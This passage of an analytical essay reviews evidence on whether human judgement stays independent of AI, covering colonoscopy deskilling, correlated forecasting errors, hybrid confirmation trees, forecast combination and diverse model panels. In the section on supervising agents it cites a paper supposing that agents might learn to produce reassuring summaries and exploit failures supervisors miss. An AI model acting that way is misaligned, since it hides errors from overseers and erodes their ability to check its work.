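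The failure in the experiment was unusually severe, since few real systems go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases. A subtler fault in a busy clinic could be harder to notice. The sets always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, and the mismatched pictures may have caused part of the final drop. The participants also could not examine the patients, which would have given them evidence beyond the recording.

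### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Even people who judge every case before seeing the AI's answer may have less to contribute after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

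*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

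The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change noticeably, so any loss may have mainly affected less dangerous growths.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other changes happened at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

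On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors' own searching had got worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. After adjustment, this smaller difference could also be due to chance. If the doctors' searching did get worse, randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI, because their control groups often consist of doctors who use AI on other days.

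Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how many found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
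| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's adjusted results differed significantly before and after AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth could have fallen by as much as 24 per cent or risen by as much as 12 per cent, so a modest loss of skill is possible. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study at a single centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in examinations without AI, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that its results may also reflect the doctors' growing experience.

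The two main studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is more a change in attention than a loss of skill. This would fit an experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited in both papers, in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths.

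In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may work harder to expose hidden parts of the bowel, where the AI can't detect them. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as generating hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

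For premise 4, it matters which growths the doctors stopped finding. Suppose 100 patients each have one growth, and the AI misses ten of them. If a doctor working alone begins to miss six more of the 90 growths that the AI detects, the pair still finds those six when the AI is on. If the six are instead among the ten that the AI misses, neither the doctor nor the AI finds them. The doctor's detection rate without AI falls by the same amount in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to record which growths the AI missed and count how many of those the doctors found.

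Doctors can also lose skill while overall results improve. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on an experiment in the health service for American veterans that gave AI devices to randomly chosen hospitals and clinics. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent where doctors had the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent elsewhere. These patients benefited, but the result does not show how well the doctors would have done if the devices had failed.

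### People who supervise AI agents

Colonoscopists who use AI still perform every examination themselves. But people who supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction, may stop doing the underlying work altogether. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this weakens the abilities people need to supervise the agent.

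In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong. An AI agent adds to the problem by producing plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and by repeatedly asking for permission to continue. People get tired of approving requests and start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

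These shortcuts can make different people miss the same faults. If a hundred programmers accept any code that passes its tests, they will all miss a fault that the tests do not cover, even if each would have written the program differently.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired supervisors approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may favour agents that produce reassuring summaries, which are even harder to check. An agent might also learn which failures its supervisor is unlikely to notice. The remaining errors would then be concentrated where people do not look, which is the opposite of what premise 4 requires.

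The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas someone using an agent has to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This is a real difference, but the paper's evidence for lasting harm comes largely from self-reports and from studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation. A direct test would follow people for a year or more as they supervise agents, and measure how many agent errors they catch at the beginning and at the end.

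Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Planted errors are especially useful because they measure what share of the AI's mistakes a person would correct. The estimate is rough, since a supervisor who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent, and it requires planted errors that resemble the agent's real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view before seeing the AI's, a method that failed in the heart-sound experiment.

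### Many people who consult the same models

Even people who keep their skills and follow AI advice only some of the time can lose much of their value as a crowd. Suppose each person in a crowd follows the same model on a random half of their questions and judges independently on the rest. Suppose also that the people and the model are equally accurate and make independent errors. Two people both follow the model on a quarter of questions, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25. A thousand such people are worth about four independent judges, according to the formula for effective votes. If each person used a different model but the models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, the thousand would still be worth only about five.

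*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the source of that figure for three models' forecasting errors, also tests whether such errors had spread to people. It uses forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the probability of future events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the paper compares the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

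The models had no detectable influence on the crowd's forecasts after allowing for the crowd's movement towards what eventually happened. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but this was often also the direction of the outcome. If the models' average forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd's forecast rose by an estimated half a point more than it otherwise would have (95 per cent confidence interval: half a point less to one and a half points more).

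This null result is weak evidence that people have stayed independent. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. The later forecasts were made as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three models, including GPT-4o, existed. The test could therefore detect AI influence only if the chatbot available at the time made errors similar to theirs, and it cannot show how much people rely on AI now.

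The paper also compares the topics on which people and models were too confident that an event would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the probability by an average of 25 percentage points. The similarity seemed to disappear afterwards, but with so few topics the change could easily be due to chance. The early similarity suggests that models learned some of these errors from people. Researchers who find shared errors among people who use AI therefore need to know how many errors those people shared before they used it.

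Models may also affect people's views without making them more alike. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots agreed with users more often than other people did, and users trusted the more agreeable chatbots more. A chatbot that agrees with everyone could leave a crowd's views as varied as before while making each person more certain of their own mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes an experiment that randomly gives some forecasters AI help and others none. This experiment could measure both effects, but it would have to compare the forecasters with one another as well as with the model.

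### The hybrid confirmation tree

One remedy is to stop asking people to combine their judgement with the AI's. In Berger and colleagues' "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person decides only if the first two disagree.

Suppose that each person is right with probability h, the AI system with probability m, and all their errors are independent. If both people would be right, the tree gives the right answer whatever the AI's answer is. If both would be wrong, it gives the wrong one. If only one of them would be right, the AI's answer settles the case. The accuracy of the tree is therefore

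h² + 2h(1 − h)m

When the AI is exactly as accurate as the people, the tree is as accurate as a majority vote among three people. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, both methods give the 78.4 per cent calculated earlier for a panel of three. The tree needs an average of 1.42 people per case, while a vote that uses a third person only to break ties needs 2.42.

In the six collections of past decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, the tree outperformed a majority vote of three people while using 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than a vote of 15 people in all six. An organisation can adjust the tree according to which errors do more harm. For example, if the AI flags every scan as suspicious, the tree clears a patient only when both people do. If the AI flags none, the tree reports a tumour only when both people find one.

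The tree would not have fully protected patients from the failing AI in the heart-sound experiment. The table shows the formula's results for people who are right 80 per cent of the time when working alone.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the tree | First person and AI disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.8% | 26% of cases |
| 60% | 83.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 50% |
| 0% | 64.0% | 80% |

The tree does better than one person working alone only if the AI is right more than half the time. But it also gives anyone who keeps records a warning when the AI fails, because the rate of disagreement rises from about one case in four to four in five. A doctor who sees the disagreements one at a time may attribute them to their own mistakes, and the participants' falling confidence suggests that some of them did.

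The tree differs from the view-first procedure mainly in keeping the first answer unchanged, and a rule determines how much that answer counts. In the heart-sound experiment, people could withdraw their first answer after seeing the AI's, and an exaggerated claim about the AI's accuracy gave them a reason to do so. In the tree, disagreement leads to a fresh judgement from someone else, so nobody has to decide whether they or a machine with an impressive record is more likely to be right.

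This explanation still needs a direct test, because the two studies used different tasks and Berger and colleagues reanalysed existing decisions without running the tree in a workplace. The heart-sound data are public and all participants judged the same recordings, so researchers could apply the tree to the first answers of the 24 people who answered before seeing any advice, using other members of that group as the second person.

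The tree could also work less well in a real workplace. The first person knows that an AI system is also judging the case and may take less care. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of mammography in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. The second person sees only disputed cases, so they know that the AI and a colleague disagreed and may try to guess the AI's answer. A hospital could hide the disagreement by also sending the second person some cases on which the first person and the AI agreed, though this would take more human work.

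### What has to stay separate, and what it costs

Premise 4 appears to hold when people answer before they see the AI's answer, at least while they keep their skills, but it often fails when they answer afterwards. An organisation that wants independent human judgement therefore has to have people judge before they see the AI's answer, and keep some of the information they use and some of their training separate from the AI.

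A person has separate information when they know something the AI does not, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient. If the doctor and the AI read only the same scan, a misleading scan can lead both to the wrong answer, even if neither sees the other's answer. Giving the AI the doctor's notes may make it more accurate, but any mistake in the notes then affects both judgements. To keep the information separate, the hospital has to pay for the time doctors spend examining patients, accept a less accurate AI, or both.

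Separate training means that doctors regularly work without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals also measure doctors' performance with and without it. One drawback is that patients examined without AI lose its benefits. In the American experiment by Dominitz and colleagues, access to AI raised adenoma detection by between four and five percentage points compared with other sites. If a similar clinic did one in five colonoscopies without AI, it would find adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 100. Practice on recorded or simulated cases would avoid this loss, though it may not maintain every skill needed for real examinations.

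For a separate moment of judgement, people must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and their answer must still count afterwards. In the example, where people are 80 per cent accurate and the AI is 90 per cent accurate, the hybrid confirmation tree needs 126 human judgements for every 100 cases, compared with 100 if one doctor uses the AI as an adviser. If the AI fails completely, the tree needs up to 180, at a time when the hospital may be short of staff.

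The easiest change would be to separate the doctor from the AI only at the moment of judgement, which needs little more than a form that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has entered their own. But a doctor who learned to read scans by copying the AI's answers, and has only the same scan to go on, may still make the same mistake as the AI.

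## When a less accurate human still improves the result

Premise 5 is that a person who judges a case entirely separately from an AI system can improve the result even if they are much less accurate than the system. Whether they do depends on how an organisation uses their judgement. If the answer is a number, such as the value of a house, the organisation can average the two estimates. A choice, such as whether to approve a payment, cannot be averaged, so the person usually checks the AI's answer instead.

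### Averaging two estimates

In the earlier example of nine AI systems and a human, all ten judges were equally accurate. Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to combine two forecasts when one is more accurate than the other. Let h be the typical size of the human's error, a the typical size of the AI's error and ρ the correlation between the two errors, and assume that neither forecaster is biased. If the human's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

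w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)ρha

With no weight on the human, this is a². As w rises from zero, it initially changes at a rate of 2a(ρh − a), so a little weight on the human reduces the error only if ρh is less than a. The human's estimate therefore deserves positive weight only if

ρ < a / h

and the best weight is (a² − ρha) / (h² + a² − 2ρha).

The table shows the results for a human whose typical error is 10 and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the AI's.

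| AI's error | Correlation must be below | Best weight for the human | Error of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 50% | 8.4 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 23% | 6.65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6% | 4.97 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The human adds almost nothing once the AI's errors are half as large as the human's, even though the human gets no worse as the AI improves.

Now suppose the organisation pairs the AI whose error is 5 with a second, equally accurate AI, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The pair's error is 4.47, so the second AI helps much more than the human, even though its errors are more correlated with the first AI's. The human would help as much only if their errors were uncorrelated with the first AI's. If the organisation already averages the two AI systems, the best weight for a human whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with each AI's is zero. Premise 3 can therefore be true while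 premise 5 is false.

A badly chosen weight can also make the result worse than the AI alone. If the organisation gave equal weight to the human and the AI with an error of 5, the pair's error would be 6.4, and any weight above about 12 per cent on the human would do harm. Finding the right weight is difficult because a correlation of 0.4 measured on 100 past cases is typically off by about 0.08, and the human stops helping once the correlation reaches 0.5. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly in practice and that simple combinations often beat sophisticated ones, but equal weights would not work here because the two forecasters differ so much in accuracy.

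Recent forecasting data suggest that human and AI errors can be too strongly correlated for averaging to help. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. By Bates and Granger's rule, a human forecast on ForecastBench would deserve some weight only if the human's typical error was no more than about 4 per cent larger than the AI's. On the survey experiments, the human's typical error could be up to about four and a half times the AI's.

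Byun and Wilder asked when people who are unsure how good an AI system is can be certain of benefiting from it. They proved that people can be certain if the AI's predictions track the truth to some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with their own. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee holds only if the AI is more informative or the human is less accurate. They tried several prompts to make the model's errors differ from people's, such as asking it to argue against the obvious answer, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

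The figure of 0.96 calls for caution, partly because it includes what nobody could have foreseen. The average squared error on ForecastBench was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model. Answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25, so either these forecasts were very poor or the paper uses an unusual scale. The study also compares people who use AI with people alone, so it does not directly test whether people improve on the AI.

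### Checking answers one at a time

The usefulness of checking depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, and how often they object when the AI is right. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. A human checker catches 37 of them, because the committees in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 37 per cent of Sonnet's errors. The checker also objects to 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, or 5 per cent. (The committees disagreed with a much larger share of Sonnet's correct answers.) The checker raises 532 objections in total, and the table shows how many wrong decisions remain under different ways of handling them.

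| Treatment of objections | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 100 |
| Replace the AI's answer with the checker's | 558 |
| Take a further look that is right 90% of the time | 116 |
| Take a further look that is right 95% of the time | 90 |
| Take a further look that is always right | 63 |

Letting the checker overrule the AI produces more than five times as many errors, because only 7 per cent of the checker's objections are justified. An objection should therefore prompt a further review, which improves the results only if it is right in more than 93 per cent of the disputed cases.

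The further check needs better evidence, such as a laboratory test or a phone call to the customer. A second person with the same information and abilities as the first would not be good enough. If this person also caught 37 per cent of the AI's errors and objected to 5 per cent of its correct answers, independently of the first, changing an answer only when both objected would leave about 111 wrong decisions.

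Amin and colleagues illustrate how much independent evidence can add when a problem is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient, a flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both examine the patient and raise a flag, and their errors are independent among both sick and healthy patients, the chance is 83.1 per cent. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one flag would not.

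### When checking is worth the cost

Suppose each of 10,000 checks costs £2, each further look costs £50, and the further look is always right. The total cost is £46,600, or about £1,260 for each of the 37 errors caught. Checking is worthwhile for payments where a typical error costs £5,000, but not for product descriptions where it costs £20.

If a new AI system makes only ten errors in 10,000 decisions and the checker's two rates stay the same, the cost rises to about £12,200 per error caught. The checker catches fewer than four errors on average, but still objects to about 500 correct answers. A further look at these objections must be right more than 99 per cent of the time to avoid introducing more errors than it removes. As AI improves, checking is therefore worthwhile only for more serious failures. If an uncaught error could cost £1 million, a checker who is much less accurate than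 the AI would still be worth paying for.

An organisation may not need a further look when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. In the original example, letting the checker overrule the AI would prevent 37 errors and introduce 495. That would still be worthwhile if each prevented error would have done more than about 13 times as much harm as each introduced one. This may be true when a checker can stop a machine, if an unnecessary stop delays work by a few minutes and a missed fault could injure someone.

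These calculations assume the checker remains attentive. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that as AI improves, it becomes more expensive to motivate employees to inspect carefully, because they know they are unlikely to find anything. With the better AI system in this example, a checker would see one error per 1,000 cases. If boredom reduced the share of errors caught from 37 to 10 per cent, each error caught would cost about £45,000.

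### What happens when people can overrule a better AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the combination beat its better member in only 30 per cent of cases. These experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they mostly involve older AI systems.

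*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven clinical studies. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns show how many times they kept their original diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Rightly kept | Wrongly kept |
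|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Campagner and colleagues proved that, when the AI is more accurate and people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, people using the AI do better than the AI alone only if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. The doctors did not meet this condition in any of the four studies where the AI was more accurate, and each time they did worse with the AI than it would have done alone. The largest gain, on the spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images.

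The paper describes these four results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts suggest instead that the doctors corrected the AI often enough but usually didn't accept its corrections. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own answer 59 to 84 per cent of the time.

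A second person can be more likely to side with the AI than someone whose answer it has contradicted. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. People who saw advice that contradicted their own answer accepted it 34 per cent of the time when it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In the tree, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer sided with it 71 per cent of the time when it was right and against it 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice on all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

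This supports sending disagreements to someone else, but it does not show that people improved on the AI. On average, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements per 100 cases and wrong in about 13. At the rates that Berger and colleagues report, the second person would settle about 21 of those 34 disagreements correctly, the same number as if they had always sided with the AI. The second person's ability also matters. For people of middling ability, the tree was 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice when the second person was a high performer, but 3.3 points less accurate when they were a low performer.

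### Information the AI lacks

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study of 227 professional radiologists, provides the best evidence that less accurate people can still contribute. The AI saw only chest X-rays, yet it was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists' average performance improved when they were given the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory results, but not when they were shown the AI's predictions. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five other experienced radiologists, so the results reflect agreement with experts rather than confirmed disease.

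Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. This division can satisfy premise 5 without averaging or checking, since a person who is less accurate overall may still be more accurate on the cases they receive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found in a fact-checking experiment that the best policy used the AI's prediction when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people. The policy also showed people the AI's prediction, but this added negligible benefit.

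This method requires an AI system whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not in Shi and colleagues' tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement when the AI's confidence was more informative.

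People also fail to use much of the information available to them. In a face-judging experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI system's predictions provided about 65 per cent of the value that all the available information could have added, and people's unaided decisions provided about 15 per cent. When people saw the predictions, their decisions still provided only about 30 per cent. The AI and the people relied on different features of the faces, so overlapping evidence alone does not explain the low figure.

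### A proposed limit on human-AI teams

Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that if the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member. The 1,847 pairs above it gained only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The threshold fell as the number of possible answers increased, from about 0.74 with two answers to 0.20 with 16.

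The experimental pattern is plausible, but the proof of a strict limit is not convincing. The paper states that two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time can improve on one another only if their correlation is below 0.8. But its formula gives a threshold of 3.2 for these judges, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper does state that the formula is exact only for judges barely better than chance.

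A high correlation between two judges' errors limits the gain from combining their answers but does not rule it out. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and disagree on only 2 per cent, which means that their errors have a correlation of 0.94. Each is right on half the disagreements. If whichever judge is more confident is right on 60 per cent of them, following that judge improves accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a gain requires a way to recognise disagreements in which the person is more likely to be right.

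### When a weaker AI is the better partner

An organisation that wants to keep people involved might do better with a less accurate AI system. When the human whose typical error is 10 was paired with an AI whose typical error is 5, and their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the combined error was 4.97. Pairing the same human with an AI whose typical error is 5.5, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the human's, would give a combined error of 4.82. The less accurate AI makes the better pair because it uses information that the human lacks.

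Alex Moehring, one of the researchers in the radiology study, says in the Wharton discussion that a slightly weaker AI trained on separate information can sometimes improve a team's performance. It also prevents people from counting the same evidence twice. In an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), he suggests training AI systems on information that people are not already considering. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) reach a related conclusion on theoretical grounds, that maximizing an AI's overall accuracy in training is generally not best when people will combine its predictions with other evidence.

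When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments, its average squared error rose by 23 per cent, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining people's forecasts with the contrarian ones gave an average squared error of 0.00490, slightly lower than the 0.00510 from combining them with the model's normal, more accurate forecasts. This is a reason to choose AI partners by the team's results. It is a weaker reason to keep the human, because an organisation could also combine the two versions of GPT-5 with each other.

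### Chess

Chess is the best-known case in which human help is said to have stopped improving computer play. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue as world champion, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in working with the machines, and the story became a popular argument for human-AI partnership.

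Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, so a person who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. Human help therefore probably adds little or nothing now, but the evidence for this is indirect. The teams in 2005 had different computers, programs and preparation, so their results don't show how much the amateurs themselves contributed. Today's results are also hard to interpret. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, most top-level games end in draws, so an occasional improvement by a human would rarely affect the score. A better test would have the same program play on the same hardware with and without a human partner, from starting positions that make draws less likely.

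Even a clear result in chess would provide little evidence about work in which people know things that the AI does not, because a chess player and a program both see the whole board. A radiologist who has read the patient's history knows more than an AI that has seen only the X-ray, but loses that advantage if the AI also gets the history.

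## Whether diverse AI systems could replace human judgement

A person with the same information as an AI system can still help by making different mistakes, but so can a second AI system that errs differently from the first. Premise 6 is that no set of AI systems could supply the independence that people supply. Current models mostly don't supply it, since models from rival developers share many errors, but the premise also covers any future system.

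### Minds designed to differ

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives. They argue that it could get more diversity by designing a wide range of AI minds than by consulting people, and that those minds would use much less energy. They suspect that people who expect otherwise start from a pleasant outcome, such as AIs keeping humans around, and then look for reasons an AI would want it.

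The claim about the range of possible minds is hard to dispute. Human brains all follow one biological plan, and people learn through the same few senses. A designer of AI systems can vary what a system perceives, what it learns from and how it learns, and could also copy a person. If a system reproduced one doctor's judgements exactly, including the mistakes, its errors would overlap with other systems' errors just as much as the doctor's do. Anyone who defends premise 6 as permanently true has to explain why nobody could ever build such a system.

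Making a system different is much easier than making it both different and accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to build varied systems that are all good at the task, because they are discussing a superintelligence that could presumably work this out. Their reply is therefore a strong objection to premise 6 as a claim about all future systems, but it gives no reason to think a hospital could buy a suitable second reader today.

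### One system built from many judgements

Varied judgements do not have to come from separate organisations. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm could run every firm's separate algorithm internally and make the same hires as a polyculture. It could also do better by combining information from the separate algorithms about each candidate.

They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate, equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under polyculture, each firm had its own estimate with its own random error. In a third arrangement, the ensemble, every firm used the average of these separate estimates. They scored each arrangement from 0, for hiring the worst possible people, to 1, for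 hiring the best.

The ensemble did best both when firms took turns hiring one person each and when every firm filled ten jobs at once. Polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat worse. With ten firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16, and every hiring decision benefits.

This gain depends on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten estimates would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.40. The simulation shows that one system can make good use of many independent judgements, but it doesn't show where those judgements would come from. If the ten estimates were ten managers' opinions, the ensemble would still depend on the managers' judgement.

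Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble in practice. For example, one firm's algorithm might use a personality test, and another's might use applicants' social media posts. If each source adds little to the other, the designer of a central system may not think it worth paying for both.

### Choosing a more varied panel

Organisations can already make a panel of AI systems more varied by choosing its members carefully. Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five (201,376) and of seven (nearly 3.4 million) from their 32 models on each of four sets of questions. In all eight comparisons, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied, according to the spectral measure of diversity, than the panel made up of the most accurate individual models.

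Replacing one or two members of a panel of the most accurate models raised its spectral diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed ranked among the six most accurate, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The panel improved because the strong models had largely duplicated one another.

These gains are modest. With 1,000 items, 0.1 percentage points is a single item, and Li and colleagues compared the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so luck may account for some of the improvement. The panels also had little variety to begin with. When classifying online comments as toxic or not, the seven most accurate models had about as much variety as 1.8 randomly drawn human answers, and a 56 per cent increase would raise that figure only to about 2.8.

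Li and colleagues also reordered the answer options, which changed some of the models' answers. In 86 of 91 comparisons, however, the panel's errors stayed more alike than they would have if a model had changed its answers independently of the other models.

Choosing a varied panel also requires a good measure of variety. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined five measures and found that one of them mostly reflects how inaccurate the models are. Kim calls this measure strict diversity. It is the share of questions that two models do not both get right, and it follows the formula

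strict diversity = 2 × average error rate − share both get wrong

Two models that are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and both wrong on 5 per cent have a strict diversity of 15 per cent. Two worse models that are each wrong on 30 per cent and both wrong on 20 per cent have a strict diversity of 40 per cent. The worse pair scores higher even though its models fail together four times as often and their errors are more correlated (0.52 compared with 0.44). In Kim's data, strict diversity had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the models' average error rate.

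Kim also counted how often a majority vote of three models was more accurate than the best of the three. This happened in 10 per cent of trios on a broad set of exam questions, 5 per cent on questions about common misconceptions and 0.6 per cent on questions that required linking several facts from documents. In every trio, another model correctly answered at least one question that the best model got wrong, but majority voting usually did not make use of this. The comparison is demanding because it assumes that someone already knows which model is best. Kim did not test methods that give some models more weight or send each question to a suitable model.

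Letting AI systems discuss a question does not reliably solve this problem. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four AI agents had to reach a joint decision. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents knew the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, so other models may also overcome this weakness.

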